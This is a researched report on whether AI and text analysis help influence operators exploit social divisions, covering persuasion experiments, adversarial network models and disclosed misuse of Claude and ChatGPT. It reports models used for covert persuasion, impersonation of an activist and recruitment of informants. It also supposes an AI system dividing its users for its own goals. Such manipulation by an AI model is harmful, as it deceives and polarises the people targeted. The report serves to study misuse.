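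Even in places devoted to activism, complaints far outnumbered reports of action, though people may act without posting about it, so the true ratio could be different. The best model scored 0.71 at recognising participation of any kind but only 0.52 at identifying its level. Most of the training examples for the two highest levels were synthetic because real ones were rare.

If Fearon and Laitin are even partly right, much of what turns a grievance into a revolt lies outside the complaint. People in two regions could write equally bitter posts about water, but only one region might have weapons, money and a government too weak to stop a rebellion.

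### Forecasting violence from the news

Researchers have had some success in predicting violence from text. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mueller and Rauh (2018) used 700,000 articles from three English-language newspapers to predict armed conflict a year ahead. They argued that earlier forecasts were much better at predicting where conflict would happen than when. Ethnic make-up and terrain hardly change, so a model that relies on them gives a country nearly the same risk every year. One well-known index of state fragility even showed Syria, Libya and Egypt becoming less fragile just before violence broke out there in 2011.

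Their method groups words that tend to appear together into topics, then measures how much of the news about a country concerns each topic. Changes in these shares helped predict the timing of conflict. Some topics, such as court proceedings, tended to receive less coverage before conflict.

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) distinguished renewed conflict from conflict that breaks out after a long peace. They used more than four million articles on over 190 countries and counted any month with at least one death from armed conflict as a month of conflict. Just after a conflict ends, the risk that another starts in a given month is close to 40 per cent, and almost 90 per cent of outbreaks happen within two years of the last one. In countries that have been peaceful for ten years, the monthly risk is about 0.2 per cent.

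They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month before continued peace. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model uses | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In the first column, three numbers about past violence do better than the news. But those numbers are almost useless for countries without recent violence, where the news is clearly informative.

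A score of 0.79 still means many false alarms because outbreaks are so rare. A model with that score might catch 60 per cent of outbreaks while raising an alarm in 20 per cent of peaceful months. In 100,000 country-months with 200 outbreaks, it would give 120 correct warnings and almost 20,000 false ones, so only about one warning in 170 would come before an outbreak. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more outbreaks. The model could be good enough for deciding which countries to examine more closely, but not for predicting an outbreak in a particular country.

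The model also did not work by finding grievances. Newspapers wrote nearly twice as much about terrorism before first outbreaks as in peaceful months, and less about trade, the economy and international relations. Most of the sources were American or British, so the text mainly records what foreign journalists and editors found worth reporting. Such coverage can show that a country is becoming unstable without revealing what its people resent.

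Newer systems extract more from text than the share devoted to each topic. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) combines text-based descriptions of the actors in a conflict with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It argues that models that extrapolate from past patterns are poor at predicting when violence will escalate or subside.

General language models have done less well so far. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) had GPT-4 predict whether conflict in five countries would escalate, de-escalate, remain stable or be absent over the next month. Without access to recent reports, it was right 75 per cent of the time for Sudan but only 27 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 per cent for Somalia. The Sudan result is weak evidence of skill, because the precision score is exactly what GPT-4 would have got by giving the same answer every time. Supplying retrieved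 documents more than halved its average error in predicting deaths in Israel but made no difference for Ethiopia.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are generally much better at forecasting. But all five countries already had recent violence, so even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can follow an ongoing conflict. To test whether a model can predict where violence will begin, researchers would need to include many peaceful countries, most of which would stay peaceful.

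## Whether knowing the divisions makes influence more effective

The fourth claim set out at the beginning is that knowing a society's divisions makes it easier to change people's minds or start quarrels. Researchers have mostly tested a narrower version, whether a political message works better when the sender knows something about the person who receives it. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, called the research on this relatively scarce and scattered. Several much larger experiments, most of them with language models, have appeared since.

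### Tailored messages

Knowing who people are helps a campaign only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose that a campaign for farm subsidies in the invented country has two messages, one about food prices and one about fairness to farmers. They raise support by these numbers of points:

| | Supporters of A | Supporters of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices | 6 | 2 | 4 |
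| Fairness | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each party gets its better message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Tailoring adds 1.5 points. If the campaign identifies people's parties with only 80 per cent accuracy, a fifth of each party gets the wrong message and the average falls to 4.9, which removes 40 per cent of the gain. If the message about food prices worked best on everyone, knowing every person's party would add nothing.

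Ben Tappin and colleagues measured the gain from targeting with real advertisements in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They tested the advertisements on one group of Americans and used the results to predict which would work best on whom. They then randomly divided over 5,000 people into four groups, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it. One group saw advertisements chosen to suit them, one saw advertisements chosen at random, one saw whichever had done best overall, and the fourth was a control group. Targeting beat the other two strategies by at least 70 per cent on average, but mainly on immigration, one of the two policies tested. According to MIT News, targeting on a single characteristic worked as well as targeting on several, so a campaign that knew only people's party would have had most of the benefit.

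In a second experiment, Tappin and colleagues used the same approach to choose which policy to raise with each person, and the advantage was smaller. Choosing issues this way is closer to how someone would use a map of divisions, although the aim was still to change people's opinions, not to divide them.

Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a prewritten set. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 do this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), a study with 8,587 participants. Messages tailored to people's demographic and political details moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be chance. One explanation for why tailoring showed no benefit, given in the University of Oxford (2024) account of the study, is that the model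 may misjudge what narrowly defined groups think. That would fit the evidence that simulated partisans are stereotypes, and a more accurate map of those groups' views might still make tailoring more effective.

Other results are more favourable to tailoring. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that people found messages more persuasive when ChatGPT had adapted the messages to their personality or values. Their studies had 1,788 participants but relied heavily on people's own ratings of the messages, which may not predict whether anyone changes their mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, published the same year, also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people overrate this kind of personalisation. Campaign staff are bad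 at judging how an advertisement will affect people unlike themselves, so they could probably gain more from testing which advertisements work than from personalising them.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages with tailored ones and with conversations. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A much larger study soon found that conversations were more persuasive.

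### Conversations with chatbots

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the ratings with a control group's. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

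The design also allowed the researchers to compare several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

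For the result in the last row, the models received, depending on the method, the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, along with nine facts such as age, ideology and party. This is about as much as a good map could reveal about one voter on one issue, yet it increased the average effect of 9.4 points by only about 5 per cent. One reason may be that people explain their views when they argue. Even a chatbot given no advance information can learn from the conversation what someone writing a poster or leaflet would have to know beforehand.

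The number of factual claims mattered more. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

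In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support moved by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbots in the two studies moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. The models tailored their arguments to each person's stated preferences, so these figures do not show how much the tailoring contributed. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), whereas the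 targets of a covert campaign would not.

Newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements, at least in surveys. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention longer. The experiment also qualifies the finding about facts, because an instruction to use information slightly helped three of the models but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

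*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive. They also beat professional canvassers, both at changing opinions and at raising money for charity. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The human persuaders were no more persuasive when they said they had relied on stories, listening or their partner's values than when they said they had relied on facts.

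In all these experiments, then, models became persuasive mainly through what they knew about the subject. Knowing the audience added little.

### Persuasion can narrow a division

Changing people's opinions on a chosen issue is a different task from dividing them, and can even bring them closer together, so none of this evidence settles whether a map of divisions is useful. The chatbots moved opponents most, and the Trump and Harris chatbots strengthened existing supporters only slightly. Suppose that in the invented country an argument moves opponents by 0.5 on the ten-point scale of support for farm subsidies and moves supporters by 0.1. A's voters start at 4 and B's at 6. A chatbot that argued for subsidies to everyone would move A's voters to 4.5 and B's to 6.1, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 1.6. To widen the gap, an operator would have to tell each party's voters what they already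 believed, and it would grow only to 2.2 points.

Someone who wants to exploit a division may not need to change anyone's opinions. Many of A's supporters already agreed with B about water rights, so B only needed them to care more about the issue.

Experiments show that the media can make an issue seem more important to people. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Donald Kinder and colleagues secretly edited a week of television news and showed it to small groups of Americans. Viewers who saw extra stories about weak national defence came to consider defence more important, an effect called agenda-setting. They also gave President Carter's record on defence more weight when they judged him overall, which is called priming.

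Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested agenda-setting outside the laboratory. For a study published in 2017, they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose at random when groups of outlets would publish articles on an agreed subject. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote about 9 per cent more posts than usual on the broader policy area, an increase equal to about 63 per cent of a normal day's total. A few small outlets can therefore increase national discussion of an issue, but these were real news organisations with readers who trusted them, and more discussion of an issue does not necessarily split a coalition.

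### Following the party

Experiments suggest that many voters who notice they disagree with their party change their minds rather than leave the party. Geoffrey Cohen found in 2003 that liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if he told them that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if he told them that Republicans did. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope later told Americans that Donald Trump had taken either the liberal or the conservative side on various policies. Republicans tended to move towards the position they were told was his.

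Gabriel Lenz argued in 2009 that this accounts for much of what looks like priming. He followed the same voters over time and found that campaigns about an issue often taught people where their party stood, and they then adopted that position. If so, wedge issues are weaker than they appear in a table of opinions. Suppose that 60 per cent of the invented country's dissenters adopt their own party's view on water, and one in five of the rest switch parties. A then loses 13 supporters and gains 1, so B wins by 312 to 288. If no dissenters had changed their views, B would have won by 330 to 270.

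The same habit makes it easier to turn a new issue into a party dispute. In an experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, people who read that the parties were far apart on an issue followed their own party even when the other side had the stronger argument. An anonymous account lacks a party's authority, so it would probably have to imitate or provoke someone who has it.

### Raising hostility

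An experiment published in *Science* in 2025 comes closest to connecting a model's analysis of public text with a change in hostility. During the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or hostility to democracy, and the extension moved these posts up for some participants and down for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point thermometer, becoming colder among participants who saw more of these posts and warmer among those who saw fewer.

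The model only had to identify hostile posts that other people had already written, which required little information about the participants. But the researchers controlled what participants saw, which platforms can do but most outsiders can't. The shift was also small, and an effect measured after ten days may not last.

In 2020, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Facebook, with 23,377 users. For three months, they reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of these users, which did not measurably change how they felt about the other party. The two results are compatible because like-minded sources also post content that isn't hostile to their opponents. Together, the results suggest that someone who wanted to increase hostility would need to find hostile content, and that knowing which side people are on would help little.

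### An adversary in a network

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens when people influence one another afterwards. For that, researchers have built mathematical models, most of them based on the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology. Each person i has a fixed private opinion, sᵢ, and an expressed opinion, zᵢ, which is an average of the private opinion and what the person's contacts express:

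zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j. People keep adjusting until every equation holds.

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, imagine a society that agrees on some issue, with everyone at 0. An adversary with a limited budget changes people's private opinions so as to create as much disagreement as possible. In the smallest case there are two people, and the adversary moves one to +1 and the other to −1. The final opinions then depend on the tie between them. The table gives disagreement as the squared difference in opinion multiplied by the strength of the tie, and spread as the sum of squared distances from the average:

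| Strength of tie | Final opinions | Disagreement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.91 and −0.91 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 and −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | +0.09 and −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Disagreement is greatest when the tie between the two people is of medium strength, because they interact enough to argue but not enough to persuade each other. With a weak tie they remain far apart in opinion but hardly meet, while with a strong tie they talk each other out of most of the difference. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different model, tested on artificial networks and on Facebook data. Moderately connected networks were more vulnerable than either very local or completely connected ones.

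Gaitonde and colleagues found that, in larger networks, an adversary who wants both spread and disagreement does best where few ties connect one part of the network to the rest. For a given total strength of ties, the safest network connects everyone equally to everyone else. This agrees with the old argument that cross-cutting divisions protect a society. The adversary also usually gains if people form opinions in one network and live with the consequences in another, for example if they argue with strangers online and then disagree with their neighbours.

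In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) consider an adversary who takes over k accounts and gives them extreme opinions. They proved that this can raise the spread of opinion by at most 3k when opinions run from 0 to 1. With 10 accounts in a network of 1,000, the limit is 30, or 12 per cent of the largest possible spread. In simulations on artificial networks and on data from Reddit and Twitter, the damage nearly always grew in proportion to the number of accounts. Of the methods tested, one that used everyone's opinions and the whole network did best. A simple rule that needed only a rough idea of people's opinions often did nearly as well, and even choosing accounts at random worked in several cases.

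Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, asked whether an adversary could sow discord without knowing anyone's opinions. They found that knowing the network's structure was enough to identify a small set of influential users. So in these models, knowing how people are connected can partly replace knowing what they believe.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The models treat every opinion as a single number and assume that people always move towards their contacts' opinions. They leave out hostile reactions, such as blocking an account that has suddenly become extreme or responding to an insult by moving further away. The issue is also given in advance, so the models can't show the value of finding the right one, which may be where knowledge of a society matters most.

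### When elites can choose the division

A foreign operator usually wants disagreement for its own sake, but a government might have other reasons to want it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The rulers know which policy they want now but may want the opposite next year. An evenly split public is the cheapest to move in either direction, so whenever the rulers change opinion, they move it towards an even split. They do so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

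Competition can reverse this. Suppose two rival groups alternate in power, winning a policy is worth 1 to each, and moving a share x of the public costs 25x². Moving 20 per cent of the public costs 1, so neither group will move more than that. The next government can easily overturn a 60 per cent majority, but a 75 per cent majority is safe because overturning it would mean moving at least 25 per cent of the public. The current government therefore has a reason to build broad agreement. If AI reduces the cost to 4x², moving half the public costs 1, and any majority short of unanimity can be overturned. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, high costs could keep society cohesive, while low costs led to an even split.

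The model counts any even split as maximal polarization, so its result is less about fault lines than the word "polarization" suggests. In the invented country, the tax rise and calendar reform would count the same, even though only the tax rise set the parties against each other. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the rulers put it until someone spends resources to move it again, which experiments with chatbots give reason to doubt.

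Knowledge of voters has a more direct use in another formal model. *Political influence through microtargeting*, by Eldar and Hidir, assumes that voting takes effort and that campaign messages lead people to learn about their own preferences. With realistic parameter values, a campaign in the model does best by targeting groups that favour its opponent, which could explain negative campaigning. It would need to know who supports whom, but in most democracies parties already roughly know this from past election results.

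### Reach, attention and trust

Many researchers doubt that a lack of knowledge about divisions holds influence campaigns back. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as the critical bottleneck, since it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI without being paid. In the 2026 experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign also has to reach people, and platforms may check identities more strictly as AI improves.

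The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Suppose an operator in the invented country gets 5 of every 1,000 adults to have such a conversation. If each moves by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by 0.065 points. Tailoring that made the conversations 5 per cent more effective would raise this to 0.068 points, while reaching 10 of every 1,000 adults would raise it to 0.129. Knowledge of divisions therefore adds much less than a larger audience does, unless it also helps the operator reach people, perhaps by identifying subjects that make them stop and reply.

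Distrust of chatbots may be less of an obstacle to persuasion than it seems. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them and still changed their minds, and research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people in these studies had agreed to take part and had no reason to think the chatbot belonged to a hostile government.

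According to Vargiu and Nai, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but even that can matter a great deal in a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. With a margin that small, though, almost anything could have changed the result, including the weather, and a campaign can't usually tell in advance where a few hundred votes will matter. Its opponents can also use the same tools.

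Effects might also accumulate. In the 2025 study, around 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If a monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the total survived until the next one, the shift would eventually reach about 17 points just after each conversation and fall to about 7 just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely, since fewer of the arguments would be new. Outsiders also find repeated exposure the hardest thing to arrange.

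Companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could therefore flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier that wanted to divide its users, or a widely used AI system that wanted to do so in pursuit of its own goals, would have less need to map their disagreements from public posts, because many users would have described their politics to it in private.

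## What influence operators have done with social divisions and with AI

Campaigns to inflame social divisions are much older than language models. One of the best documented was run by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 presidential election. They did this without AI, so their results are a useful baseline for judging what AI has added.

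### The Internet Research Agency

The agency learned about American divisions partly by sending two employees through nine states in June 2014 to gather information, according to the indictment US prosecutors filed in 2018. In 2016, staff posing as Americans got advice from a real activist in Texas, who told them to concentrate on "purple" states, where neither party dominates. The agency also tracked how many people its posts reached and how many liked, shared or commented on them, which would have shown it which subjects drew the most response.

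Anyone who followed American news could have said that the agency's subjects, such as race and Islam, were divisive. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2019 that about two-thirds of the agency's Facebook advertising contained a term related to race, and that the agency targeted no group more than African Americans. The agency also took both sides of the same dispute. In May 2016, two of its Facebook pages, one for Texan patriots and one for Muslims, called opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people came to both.

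Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. The best evidence on whether such posts changed anyone's mind comes from Twitter. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans more than once during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure to the Russian accounts was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1 per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of it. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

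One per cent of that sample is about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a strong effect on the most exposed. It also leaves out Facebook and Instagram, but it makes a large effect on the average Twitter user unlikely. The agency had picked real and bitter divisions and still seems to have changed little, which suggests that exploiting the divisions was harder than finding them.

### Studying audiences

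Most public evidence on how influence operators use AI comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigate misuse of their own models and describe some of the operations they have shut down. Both usually rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades anyone.

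Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the clearest case of a model helping to map a country's divisions. An Istanbul technology company used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it targeted disputes about race, religion and royalty. It also ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site. Anthropic found no evidence that any of this reached real communities and rated it Category Two.

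Malaysians call these three subjects the "3R", and politicians regularly warn one another not to stir them up, so the company didn't need AI to find the divisions. AI may have helped it work out where each one mattered most, which would be useful to a campaign with limited money. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the profiles were accurate, and census figures on ethnicity and religion don't show whether people in a constituency resent one another.

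Another customer used Claude to infer people's positions from their posts, much as researchers did in the stance-detection studies. The customer was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or someone acting for it. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time by users in Iran and the Persian Gulf and asked for each user's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with confidence ratings. The resulting briefings were written in the style of a government report. They broke sentiment down by nationality and recommended counter-narratives. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages of the company's surveillance service had been used on real targets.

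The most detailed study of individuals came from an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an exiled opposition group. It collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of these people. The group's messages attacked both the government and supporters of the former monarchy, its main rivals in the opposition. This division within the opposition is real and could matter a great deal if the government weakened, but the MEK has been on one side of it for decades.

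Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a similar approach to individuals on a larger scale. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, who described the documents publicly in August 2025, said the company had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. Its system was meant to collect social media posts, build profiles from them and use the Chinese model DeepSeek to help write tailored messages. The documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election. Beijing already knows that Taiwan's central division is over relations with China. GoLaxy denied profiling people psychologically or working on elections. Companies also tend to exaggerate what their products can do, and the documents are not independent evidence of the system's reach or effect.

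AI can already replace some local knowledge, though the best example is from espionage. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who apparently spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked the messages for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. It also helped identify people who might be receptive because they had money troubles, were separated from their families or were disillusioned. Anthropic describes the outreach as credible but doesn't report that anyone was recruited. A model could presumably help a foreign propagandist sound local in the same way.

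### Writing content

Most of the disclosed operations used AI to write. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a typical one, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Posing as Americans, they posted comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They took the grievance from the news, including a regional paper's reporting on power prices. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, said in remarks quoted by CyberScoop that the campaign was jumping on the bandwagon of a "genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". In one work report, the operators also discussed testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, as the Internet Research Agency had done by hand. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's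 own activity.

A French digital advertising agency used Claude in an operation that ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operation sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which recalls the two rallies in Houston. It also sometimes added a political angle to a story that had none. Its politics seemed to depend on who was paying. A large share of its early activity supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement.

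In Kenya, one person used Claude to produce batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public comment. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. This resembles a wedge strategy in that it apparently aimed to weaken a rival alliance, but the tweets asserted a split without raising an issue that might cause one. According to Anthropic, the operator had already settled the core messages and used Claude to produce tweets in volume and make them sound natural. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic could find no real audience for the political tweets.

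A man in rural Bangladesh automated even more of the work. He had Claude write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and attacked its opponents. Matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms. He aimed the material at the party's own rural supporters, many of whom had limited literacy. In the earlier worked example, telling people what they already believe was the only strategy that widened the gap between the parties, but nobody has measured whether these stories did so.

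An operation's reach rarely depended on how well its content was written. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same model and the same prompt, the difference probably had more to do with the accounts than with the text. The batch included no tweets by a human writer, so the comparison doesn't show whether those would have done better or worse.

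Influence operators can use established media to reach an audience that a new account lacks. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts for a radio station that the Wagner Group set up in 2017. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it.

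### Running accounts

Some operators have also used a model to decide what fake accounts should do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a political persona, and the service used Claude to decide when it should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The operators seemed to aim for steady contact over a long period. The accounts mostly promoted moderate views, which shows that automating an influence operation doesn't necessarily make it divisive.

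By 2026, operators could leave more of the work to agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The MEK-linked group ran several accounts through a shared agent, whose stored instructions let it keep producing content without someone directing every session. The agent also impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved.

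Of the disclosed cases, this one comes closest to the conditions under which chatbots were persuasive in experiments. The contacts talked about politics for as long as they wanted with someone they thought they knew. But Anthropic has no measure of whether their opinions changed and could not determine how much genuine engagement the group's accounts drew.

### Monitoring results

A surprising amount of the AI use in influence operations consists of writing to bosses and clients, who want to know what they are getting for their money. The OpenAI report from February describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One province alone claimed to have 300 operators. According to one update, their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of these had received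 over 300 shares or comments. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the posts, by the count of operators who had reason to make their results look good.

The same user had earlier asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became prime minister. The request already listed themes, including immigration, the cost of living, Takaichi's alleged far-right leanings and American tariffs. The tariff theme was meant to draw attention away from relations with China, so the operators were trying to change which issue mattered most, as in Riker's account of politics. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views and a meme with 108.

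The most far-reaching of these operations also used ChatGPT mainly for internal reporting. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, exposed a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the group recruited local people, who did real research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. It also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

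OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the group using its models to write campaign material. The operation stood out for its staff, its front organisation and its access to news outlets. An Iranian operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and one outlet that published them had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

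A model can also summarise what the public is saying, but an operator may learn little from a summary of its own fake activity. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, and the platform also let users choose how many artificial views an account should receive.

Governments have been more serious about monitoring their critics. Police and contractors in China used Claude to produce regular briefings that rated news and posts by political sensitivity, and in one case to recommend how to "control" ten named citizens. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. These users wanted to identify the government's critics so they could silence them. For people under such governments, such monitoring may be a more immediate danger than a foreign campaign to divide them.

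### Whether AI found a new division

None of the disclosed cases shows AI discovering a division that its operators did not already know about. In most of them, it is fairly clear where the division came from:

| Operation | Division | Where it came from | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Immigration, living costs, far-right links, tariffs | The user's own list | Almost no engagement found |
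| "Data Center Bandwagon", from China | Who pays for data centres' electricity | An existing debate in the news | No meaningful breakout |
| Turkish company in Malaysia | Race, religion, royalty | Long-standing public disputes | Category Two |
| Local operator in Kenya | Government and opposition | Messages settled before using Claude | Category One |
| MEK-linked group in Iran | Government, monarchists, MEK | The group's own rivalries | Category Two |
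| Local operator in Bangladesh | Awami League and its opponents | Existing party conflict | Category Three |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Russia and France, government and opposition | Talking points the operator supplied | Category Four |
| Russian front in Latin America | Ukraine's reputation, domestic politics | Not reported | Category Five |

The closest exception may be the user linked to Rybar, who asked ChatGPT how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and so probably didn't know much about those countries' internal disputes. The same user also drew up ideas for a campaign in Madagascar, including inflaming protests there. But OpenAI does not report that the model suggested what the protests should be about, and it found no sign that the campaign took place.

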